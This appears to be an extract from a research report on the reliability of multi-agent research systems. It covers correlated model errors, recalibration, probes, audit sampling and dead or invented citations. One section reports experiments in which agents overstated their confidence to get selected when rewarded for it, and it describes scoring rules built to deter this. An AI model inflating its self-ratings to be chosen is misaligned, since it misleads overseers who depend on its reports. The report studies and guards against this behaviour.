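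These loops reused the same questions in every round, which adds distortions that the simple formula leaves out. But their scores came from questions with known answers, while a subagent's rating of its own finding isn't checked against any, so there is little reason to expect the subagent's errors to be smaller.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Keeping only the answers that several agents agree on should reduce errors if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three subagents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they all repeat the same web page, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. If they repeat the same page on half of the questions and work independently on the rest, a unanimous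 answer is right 76% of the time, so most of the benefit is lost.

Subagents can make the same mistake even when they read different pages. Those that run on the same model may misunderstand a term in the same way. An orchestrator can also put a false assumption into every subagent's instructions. If the instructions assume that a chip plant has a fixed opening date, for example, each subagent may look for the date without checking whether one exists.

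When several judges rate the same finding, the loss from shared errors depends on the average correlation between them, ρ. For n judges whose errors have variance 1, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. Independent judges would give 1 ÷ n. The group is therefore equivalent to this number of independent judges:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of an effective number to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. As the number of judges grows, their effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two independent judges.

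This kind of shared error affects the rating of a particular finding, so it can change the order, unlike a judge's general generosity. In the example of ten findings, averaging the ratings of ten independent judges would raise the share of the winner's rating that reflects true quality from 50% to 91%. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise only to 65%.

Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no questions, using a model in which one hidden factor makes the voters' errors correlated. If every voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation on the hidden scale is 0.5, the majority is wrong about 12% of the time, even with infinitely many voters.

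### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

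Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even after the analysis accounted for shared company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

This similarity also affects grading. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself.

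The pattern continues in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The table covers 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for such judges. The ten open judges are five small models, each run with two prompt styles.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
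|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges come from three different companies, but together they carried only as much independent information as 1.4 judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges with the same accuracy would be. The effective number of judges, 1.4 here, measures only independence. The mixed group had the most independent information, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three stronger judges because its average member was much weaker.

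Changing the prompt style or training seed did little to make judges' errors independent. On RewardBench, errors were as strongly correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. An orchestrator that gives one model five job titles, such as "skeptic" or "economist", may therefore get much less than five independent opinions.

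Average correlations can understate how often all models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Voting cannot recover the right answer to these problems because no model gave it. The 5.2% estimate has a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

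Shared errors can affect ratings as well as answers. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, most of the predictions that the three raters had in common before the work were wrong.

### When agents know that a high rating pays

The errors described so far have been accidental. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exaggerate when a higher rating gets them selected. For each of 200 web queries, six agents proposed documents, and the two that stated the highest confidence were selected. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

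The researchers held each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final rating under different rules. Agents were eligible if their initial rating was below the cutoff for selection.

| Rules given to the agent | Change in average confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No payoff | Baseline | 0% |
| Selection pays | +0.218 | 95.8% |
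| Selection pays, plus a score for honest confidence | +0.070 | 51.6% |

New information cannot explain the increase, because the documents and evidence did not change. Ordinary variation from asking twice cannot explain it either. In the condition without a payoff, ratings moved by 0.185 on average from their initial values, but no eligible agent's rating rose above the cutoff.

The honesty score was based on the Brier score, which normally rewards an agent for stating its real belief. Suppose an agent believes its finding is right with probability q but reports r. Its expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (r − q)² depends on the report, so the penalty is lowest when r equals q, and exaggerating by d adds d² to the penalty.

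If η is the weight of the honesty score and selection brings a gain of b, exaggerating just enough to win pays whenever:

b > η × d²

Suppose an agent's belief is 0.60 and it needs to report 0.71 to be among the winners. Exaggerating by 0.11 incurs a penalty of 0.0121 × η. If selection is worth 1, the weight η must be at least 83 to deter the exaggeration. If the agent needs to add only 0.01, η must be at least 10,000. No fixed weight can keep every agent honest, because an agent that crosses the cutoff gets the full gain however little it exaggerates, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny.

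In the web experiment, b and η were both 1, so any exaggeration of less than 1 increased an agent's payoff. An agent that maximized its payoff would have crossed the cutoff whenever it could, but about half of the eligible agents did not cross it. When the researchers gave agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed under the same scoring rule. Some models had probably failed to work out that exaggeration would increase their payoff, or had taken the honesty score as a request to be honest.

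Exaggeration can also lower the quality of what the system selects. In a simulation, a program chose the report that would earn each agent the highest reward. When the reward depended only on being selected, the documents scored 0.274 on NDCG@5, a measure of how well the top five results are ranked, compared with 0.453 when selection used the agents' original beliefs.

### Paying agents to be honest

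Zhou and colleagues propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, a rule for rewarding agents. It first subtracts the benefit of selection, so that being selected is worth nothing in itself. A selected agent then loses the reported value of the finding it displaced, and earns credit if its own finding is right. Every agent also receives the honesty score.

With a single place worth 1, leaving out the honesty score, the selected agent's expected payoff is:

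Expected payoff = agent's belief − highest rival report

If an agent's belief is 0.60 and its best rival reports 0.70, exaggerating to win loses the agent 0.10 (0.60 − 0.70) and lowers its honesty score. If the rival reports 0.50, the agent can win honestly and gain 0.10. So it has no reason to overstate its confidence, just as a bidder has no reason to overbid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The honesty score makes the agent's exact belief the single best report. Without that score, any report that gave the same result would do equally well.

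The system checks only a random sample of findings, including rejected ones, and divides the resulting payments by the probability of a check. This leaves the expected payment unchanged but makes individual payments vary more. When the system checked one finding in ten, the variance of payments on the web queries was about 15 times as high as when it checked every finding.

Agents with the payoff tool mostly responded as intended, and the share that crossed the cutoff fell from 75.3% to 0.8%. A simpler, older rule, which only subtracts the benefit of selection and adds the honesty score, reduced the share to 2.1%, but it reproduced the honest selection on 92.5% of queries, versus 85.5% for the new rule. The new rule does better when agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely. With simulated noise, it allowed reports that changed the selection in 11.2% of cases, versus 18.6% under the simpler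 rule.

The guarantee of honesty depends on strong assumptions. Agents must act only to maximize their expected payoff in the current round, they must not collude, and the system must be able to determine whether a finding is right. The system also needs an exact figure for how much selection is worth to an agent. When the simulated benefit differed from the assumed one by 5%, the new rule reproduced the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule did so about 15% of the time.

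Honest ratings can still lead to poor choices, because the payment rule can only make agents report what they believe. In one test, agents revised their beliefs together before reporting, which improved their Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198. But selecting by these better-calibrated beliefs lowered NDCG@5, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.453 to 0.364.

Unlike these agents, ordinary subagents are not usually told that they will be rewarded for being selected. The condition without a payoff is the closest match to ordinary use, and no eligible agent crossed the cutoff in that condition. The 95.8% figure is therefore evidence that models respond to a stated incentive, not an estimate of how often subagents exaggerate in normal use. A language model also does not get to keep money or points, so the payments work only if it acts as though they matter.

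A research system could still create a similar incentive by accident. A subagent told that "only the most confident findings will appear in the report" can infer that a high rating helps get its findings included. Training could have the same effect without such an instruction. If developers reward subagents whenever the orchestrator uses their findings, they reinforce whatever led the orchestrator to choose those findings, which may include inflated ratings. The experiment did not test either possibility.

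### What the orchestrator throws away

Selection also removes correct findings that few agents share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so correct models in the minority were often outvoted.

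Several versions of the same model can create such a majority. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted a correct answer from the best model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors within that family. Counting each model as a separate vote gives a family more influence just because it has more members.

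Confidence ratings can help an orchestrator pick a correct answer that only a minority of subagents found, as they often do on hard search questions, but only if those subagents are more confident than the others. Careful research can make a subagent less confident. Suppose four subagents read that a chip plant will open in 2027 and each reports 90% confidence. A fifth finds the original press release, sees that the company only hopes to open the plant that year, and reports 50%. An orchestrator that keeps the highest-rated answer will discard the answer from the only subagent that noticed the date was uncertain.

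An honest report of failure is even easier to lose. If a subagent searches thoroughly and finds no confirmed opening date, that result is useful, but it may get a low grade under a rubric that rewards completeness because it doesn't answer the question. The evidence for this is indirect, because experiments on self-rating mostly use questions that have an answer.

Dropping negative findings also makes the positive ones misleading. Suppose 20 subagents each examine a different possible cause of the chip shortage, and none of the causes is real. If each subagent has a 5% chance of finding a spurious link, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report a cause. A reader who sees that finding without the negative results can't tell that it was the best of 20 attempts.

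Some of this selection happens before the agents begin. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that automated research can amplify publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. A search tool cannot return a failed experiment that nobody published, so five subagents may agree that a treatment works because they all found the same successful studies, even if each one searched carefully.

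Automated science systems can also introduce selection bias themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two such systems choose which machine-learning experiment to report. For sets of five completed experiments, they reversed the scores on the final test data so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 then selected that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the change. Agent Laboratory selected it in 10%, up from 1%.

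Researchers normally keep test data aside until they have chosen a method, because a score used to choose a method is no longer a fair measure of it. Readers of the finished paper can seldom tell whether test scores influenced the choice. When Luo and colleagues asked a model to detect this kind of selective reporting from the paper alone, it was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the research system's logs and code, which include the discarded experiments, it was right 70% of the time.

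## How can unreliable self-ratings be corrected?

Self-ratings that are wrong in a predictable way can still be useful. If a subagent is known to be right 60% of the time when it claims 90%, the orchestrator can treat each 90% as 60%. This correction, called recalibration, makes ratings match success rates, but it doesn't help the orchestrator tell that subagent's right findings from its wrong ones. To separate them, researchers have looked for better signals in the full record of a run, in a model's internal activations and in new ways of training. All of these methods need work that someone has already marked right or wrong, and open research questions often have no correct answer to check against.

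### Recalibration

Suppose a human checker has marked 350 of a subagent's past findings.

| Stated confidence | Findings checked | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |

The orchestrator replaces each new rating with the success rate of past findings that had the same rating, so a new 0.95 becomes 0.70. The corrections are only as precise as the data behind them. With 50 findings at the lowest level, the 0.50 has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Fitting a curve to all the data at once needs fewer findings at each level. Platt scaling, a common method, chooses the numbers a and b that best fit past outcomes in this formula:

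Corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b))

Corrected ratings help with decisions that depend on the size of a rating. If an orchestrator must only accept findings with at least a two-in-three chance of being right, it should accept those rated 0.95 in this example and research the others further. Correction doesn't change its choice if it just picks the three highest-rated findings.

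If recalibration always gives higher ratings higher corrected values, the findings stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. If it gives two different ratings the same corrected value, it only adds ties. Recalibration could improve the ranking of one model's findings only if it gave some higher ratings lower corrected values, because findings with those ratings had been right less often.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated but still poor at ranking successes above failures. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), one of the comparison methods recalibrated the token probabilities of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, on Python tasks. The recalibrated scores had almost perfect calibration (ECE 0.002), but their ranking was close to guessing (AUROC 0.52).

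### Correcting several models at once

Recalibration can change the order of findings from different models, because each model gets its own correction. If 60% of the findings that model A rates 0.90 are correct, and 75% of those that model B rates 0.70 are correct, a finding B rates 0.70 should rank above one A rates 0.90.

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, applies this idea while a system is running. For each model, MARGIN divides confidence into three bands of equal width and keeps two running averages in each band, one of the model's accuracy and one of its stated confidence. After each outcome, both averages move 4% of the way toward the latest value, so outcomes older than the last 25 or so in that band have little influence. The correction is:

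Corrected confidence = stated confidence × (average accuracy ÷ average stated confidence)

If a model's self-ratings have averaged 0.90 and it has been right 0.60 of the time, the ratio of accuracy to confidence is 0.67, and MARGIN corrects its next rating of 0.90 to about 0.60. When a band has few outcomes, MARGIN blends the band's ratio with the model's overall ratio. The band's own ratio gets half the weight after 100 outcomes.

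Armstrong shows that a model's average gives a distorted estimate of its accuracy if the average falls faster after a mistake than it rises after a success. If mistakes moved the average by 8% and successes by 4%, a model that was right 60% of the time would settle at a recorded accuracy of about 43%.

Armstrong tested MARGIN on three sets of programming tasks, with 18 open models answering each task. The system chose among the answers by a confidence-weighted vote. The table lists the results using stated confidence first, then the results using corrected confidence.

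| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.128 → 0.020 | 0.175 → 0.019 | 0.727 → 0.130 |
| More confident model is the right one, in pairs with one right answer | 46.5% → 81.7% | 49.9% → 81.3% | 42.4% → 63.4% |
| Chosen answer is right | 94.5% → 95.3% | 87.9% → 92.3% | 13.9% → 27.9% |

On BigCodeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, stated confidence was misleading for comparing models, because models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.69). Correcting the confidence ratings doubled the share of tasks on which the system chose a right answer.

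Part of that gain depends on how the system broke ties. It counted two programs as the same answer only if their code matched almost exactly, so most answers had a single vote. Many models also stated the same confidence, and the leading answers tied on 78.5% of BigCodeBench tasks before correction. The system broke these ties by the order of the models' names. Splitting them evenly would have reduced the gain from 13.98 points to 12.75. The 0.8-point improvement on HumanEval could be due to chance. Corrected voting was also compared only with uncorrected voting, and an orchestrator that already knew which model was best might do as well by using that model alone.

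### When the work changes or outcomes are missing

When MARGIN started on BigCodeBench without any earlier outcomes, four of five simpler methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) 4 to 9 points lower. One of the four ignored stated confidence and rated every answer with the model's success rate over its last 200 answers. This suggests that the models' stated confidence added little to their track records on these tasks, though a low ECE doesn't by itself make ratings that vary so little useful for choosing answers.

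The order reversed when the models moved to BigCodeBench after building up a record on HumanEval. In this test with nine of the models, ECE was 0.13 for MARGIN, 0.15 for Platt scaling updated after each answer, and 0.44 for the success rate over the last 200 answers. BigCodeBench supplied only 144 tasks, so even at the end the 200-answer window included results from HumanEval, which was easier. This slow replacement of old results probably explains much of the gap between MARGIN and the success rate, because MARGIN's ECE rose to 0.47 when each new outcome moved its averages by 0.5% instead of 4%.

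A research system can have the same problem if it learns to correct self-ratings on factual lookups and then makes forecasts. Those corrections no longer apply, even though the ratings look the same.

MARGIN also deteriorated sharply when it received fewer outcomes. In the main tests, it received feedback on whether every model's answer was right. When it received feedback only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, its ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Models that it seldom selected kept their generous corrections from HumanEval. The five alternatives did even worse, with ECEs of 0.55 to 0.64. MARGIN's ECE rose less, from 0.03 to 0.09, when the models moved to a new set of multiple-choice questions.

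An orchestrator will usually be in this second position, since people tend to check only the findings that reach the report. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking rejected answers too, but did not test how many checks would be enough. In the coding experiments, a computer could easily check every answer by running each program against a set of tests. Correcting ratings of claims about the chip shortage would require a person to research each claim, including the discarded ones.

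### A classifier that reads the whole run

To rank one model's findings better, a system needs information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) get this information from the token probabilities of the whole run. They reduce each run to 48 numbers in four groups, which describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how the first and last steps looked, and how long the run was. A logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success, learns the weights from past runs.

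The table compares a version that keeps only the most useful numbers with both the agent's stated confidence and the last step's recalibrated token probabilities.

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ECE | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Last step, recalibrated, ECE | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Classifier, ECE | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| Stated confidence, AUROC | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
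| Last step, recalibrated, AUROC | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| Classifier, AUROC | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The ranking improved most on SimpleQA's factual questions and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved greatly but AUROC rose by only 0.03, so most of the gain probably came from learning that the agent seldom succeeds. The last step's rating, recalibrated by temperature scaling, did badly on this test, perhaps because this method usually pulls high ratings toward 0.5 but can't push them below it.

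The most useful signs of failure differed between tasks. On GPQA, the first and last steps provided most of the information about whether a run would fail, and a hesitant ending after a long chain of reasoning was an especially strong sign of failure. On SimpleQA, where an agent searches and then writes up what it found, all the groups of signs except run length were about equally useful.

A classifier trained on one kind of task may therefore fail on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one on SimpleQA and applied it to other datasets without retraining. On HotpotQA, which also consists of factual questions, it worked slightly better than a classifier trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its expected calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a classifier trained directly on GPQA.

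The classifier trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam practically as well as one trained directly on that exam (AUROC 0.645), but its estimates of how often runs succeed were far off (ECE 0.50 instead of 0.03). Recalibration can correct this kind of error, so a small number of marked runs from the new exam might have been enough to fix it.

The test closest to a research agent's work used GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. A classifier trained on seven other question sets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, better than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA. But the first classifier's AUROC was lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 that rating every run at 0.50 would have scored.

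The marks in these experiments came from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge, which agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. A classifier trained this way predicts the judge's verdict, so the judge's systematic errors would carry over into the ratings. The classifier also depends on token probabilities, which retrieved text can inflate, as Kook and colleagues found with search agents.

### A probe that reads internal activations

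A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each token. Activations can contain task information that never appears in the text or the token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, and here it is used to predict whether the agent will succeed.

Mammen and colleagues tested two designs. The first, Action Representation Probe, takes the model's final-layer activations at the end of each action, such as a shell command, except the final submission. It averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and feeds these to a logistic classifier. The second, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, uses 28 numbers to summarize how far the activations move between reasoning, action and feedback, rather than what the activations are.

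Three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters worked on Linux shell, database and Python tasks for up to ten turns. The action probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for Zhang and colleagues' classifier. The probe was ahead in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, DeepSeek-Coder in the Linux shell, the movement measure did best, with 0.73. The probe requires almost no extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

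The experiment included one attempt at each task, so these figures measure how well the probe separates tasks an agent solves from tasks it doesn't. Probes may be worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, as Hathidara's agent was.

Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an API don't normally give. For these closed models, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) offers a partial substitute for probes, which uses the token probabilities that a second, open model assigns to the agent's actions.

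Mammen and colleagues chose coding tasks because they could measure success with tests instead of an LLM judge. It is still unknown whether activations reveal a wrong conclusion about history or economics as clearly as they reveal that a program will fail.

### Training models to state honest probabilities

A developer who can train the model can change the ratings at their source. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward known as RLCR, which Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, write as:

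Reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 0.90 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is:

Expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

As with other scores based on the squared error, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. An honest model's expected reward also grows with its chance of success, p, but it grows as p², which rises slowly near zero. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases. This weak incentive on hard questions may help explain why accuracy fell when Xuan and colleagues tried the same reward.

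Pavlenko and colleagues address another problem, how training assigns credit. The usual method generates a group of responses to one problem and reinforces every token in the responses that score above the group's average. If the score combines correctness with the accuracy of the confidence rating, a good solution can reinforce the poor confidence rating that follows it. Their method scores the solution only on correctness and the confidence rating only on its squared error.

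Training can discourage cautious ratings on wrong answers if it compares each rating's penalty with the average for a mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a group contains two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. Their penalties are 0.01, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.25, with an average of 0.21. Training would then reinforce the 0.7 on the right answer and discourage the 0.5 on the wrong answer, even though 0.5 was the more cautious of the two ratings on wrong answers. Pavlenko and colleagues instead compare right answers with right answers and wrong ones with wrong ones. This raises confidence after right answers and lowers it after wrong ones. Since the model has no certain way to tell which kind it has written, its best policy is to state the actual probability that its answer is right.

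They trained three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 25,000 mathematics problems and report accuracy and calibration similar to RLCR's. The main advantage is that developers don't have to find a single formula that balances accuracy and calibration. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one could make ordinary training markedly worse.

This approach needs far more known correct answers than the others do. In mathematics, a program checked final answers against the known ones thousands of times. Developers can do the same with factual questions, but not with a finding such as "export controls were the main cause of the shortage".

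### Choosing which findings people check

When no program can check the findings, people have to, and they can check only a few. Which ones they should check depends on whether the goal is to measure the subagents' accuracy or to catch as many errors as possible.

Suppose the subagents return 1,000 findings. They rate their confidence above 0.80 for 900 of them, of which 180 are wrong, and lower for the other 100, of which 50 are wrong. The true accuracy is 77%. Someone who checks only the 100 lower-rated findings will see 50% accuracy, which is compatible with any overall accuracy from 5% to 95%. A random sample of 100 would give about 77%, with a standard error of 4 points.

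Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use confidence to organize the sample. They divide outputs into confidence levels, check a random sample within each level and combine the results:

Estimated accuracy = sum over levels of (share of all outputs in the level × accuracy of the checked sample)

The ratings only sort outputs into groups, so they don't have to be calibrated as long as the checker chooses outputs at random within each group.

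The simplest way to divide the checks is in proportion to each confidence level's share of the outputs, which here means 90 checks of highly rated findings and 10 of the others. Equal shares put too many checks in small groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, most of which it had rated very highly. With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points with proportional shares and 4.56 with equal ones. The best possible division, which requires knowing in advance how accurate each level is, reached 2.41. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so using confidence levels helped only a little with proportional shares and made the estimate worse with equal ones.

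Splitting the checks equally between the groups makes more sense when the goal is recalibration. In the example of 1,000 findings, 10 checks of the low-rated group would leave its success rate uncertain by about 16 percentage points, while 50 would reduce this to 7.

Checking the least confident findings first usually catches more errors than checking at random. In the example, it finds 50 errors in 100 checks, compared with 23 for random checks. *Proxy Confidence* reports a similar benefit for agents' tool calls. With one check per run, checking the call with the lowest confidence repaired a planted error 92% of the time on one test and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for random checks.

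But this works only if low-rated findings are wrong more often than the rest. On BigCodeBench, when only one of two models was right, it was more often the less confident one, so checking low-rated answers first would have meant spending more time on right answers than checking at random. *Does confidence gating work?*, a small study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found low confidence a useful flag for human review in question answering but of little value in software engineering. Some random checks are needed to tell which case applies, because checking only low-rated findings doesn't show how often high-rated ones are wrong.

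A mixed sample can serve both purposes if the system records the probability of each check. Suppose it checks low-rated findings with probability 0.50 and high-rated ones with probability 0.05. On average, it will find 25 errors among the 50 low-rated findings it checks and 9 among the 45 high-rated ones. Each error counts as 1 divided by its probability of being checked, which gives 25 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 230 errors, the true number. The estimate is noisy because each error found among the high-rated findings counts as 20, but it isn't biased toward the findings that looked doubtful.

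### Errors in the checks themselves

Human checks can also be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the specific evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. If a checker marks a wrong finding as right, any correction based on that mark will set ratings too high.

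An LLM judge can check far more findings than a person, and people then need to check only enough of them to measure the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the true accuracy is:

Accuracy = (share accepted − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers (s) and 40% of wrong ones (f). If it accepts 84% of all findings, the true accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. Dividing by s − f magnifies measurement errors when the two rates are close, so a judge can be right most of the time and still be of little help. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be about 81% accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but measuring its error rates precisely enough for the correction would take four times as many human checks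 as checking the answers directly.

Choi and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the human checking needed in only six of 56 pairings of judge and answering model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a test with images. The six results are optimistic, because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

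A judge's measured error rates may also stop applying when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates depend on the runs the judge reads, so in general they can't be carried over from one agent to another. In the example above, suppose a new agent writes more persuasive mistakes and the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 40%. If the judge still accepts 84% of all findings, the true accuracy is 76%, but the old correction would give 80%. The paper recommends continuing to check a random sample drawn with known probabilities.

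### Questions without a correct answer

All of these methods assume that someone can eventually determine whether a finding was right, though sometimes only after a delay. If a subagent claims that a chip plant will open in 2027, the system can store the stated confidence and update its corrections when the plant opens or misses the date. MARGIN saves each rating until its outcome is known.

Other findings may never get a clear outcome. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about automating AI safety research, gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. A person has to judge this, and experts may disagree. Dividing the question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often they can. If two experts disagree about a finding, a system that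 learns from one of them will match that expert's opinion, so a low ECE would not show that its ratings are correct.

A practical compromise is to recalibrate on the parts of a report that people can check, such as dates, figures and quotations, and apply the corrected ratings only to findings of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues' classifier transferred poorly from factual questions to scientific reasoning, which is a reason not to extend the corrected ratings to the report's conclusions about causes or importance. If an orchestrator has no marked examples of such conclusions, it can report confidence in them as unmeasured instead of giving a corrected number.

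## Do the cited sources exist and support the claims?

Unlike a self-rating, a citation gives readers something to inspect, because they can open the link and compare the page with the claim. Few people will do that for a report with a hundred links, so researchers have built programs that do it automatically. In their tests, the share of citations that support the claim ranges from 17% to 94%. Part of this spread reflects real differences between systems, but much of it depends on what each program counts as a failure.

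Suppose a report states that a new chip plant will open in March 2027 and links to a company press release. This citation can fail in four ways. The press release may never have existed. It may have existed, but the link no longer opens because the company has reorganized its website. The link may open a page about a different plant. Or the page may be about the right plant but give only the year, so it doesn't support the claim that the plant will open in March.

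A program can easily test whether a link opens, but a person or a model has to read the page to judge whether it is on topic and supports the claim. A working link also doesn't prove that the cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT made up the titles of five medical references and gave them identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Links built from those numbers would open, even though the cited papers don't exist.

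### Invented links and dead links

Rao and colleagues measured how often cited links fail. Their program requested each cited page and, if the server returned an error or the connection failed, looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers classed the link as dead if the archive had a copy from any date, because the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none. They didn't count error 403 as a failure, because many publishers' sites return it to automated visitors.

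They applied this test to about 23,000 links from ten systems dating from 2025 or earlier, which had all answered the same 100 research questions.

| System | Links | Invented | Dead | Total that failed to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
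| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |

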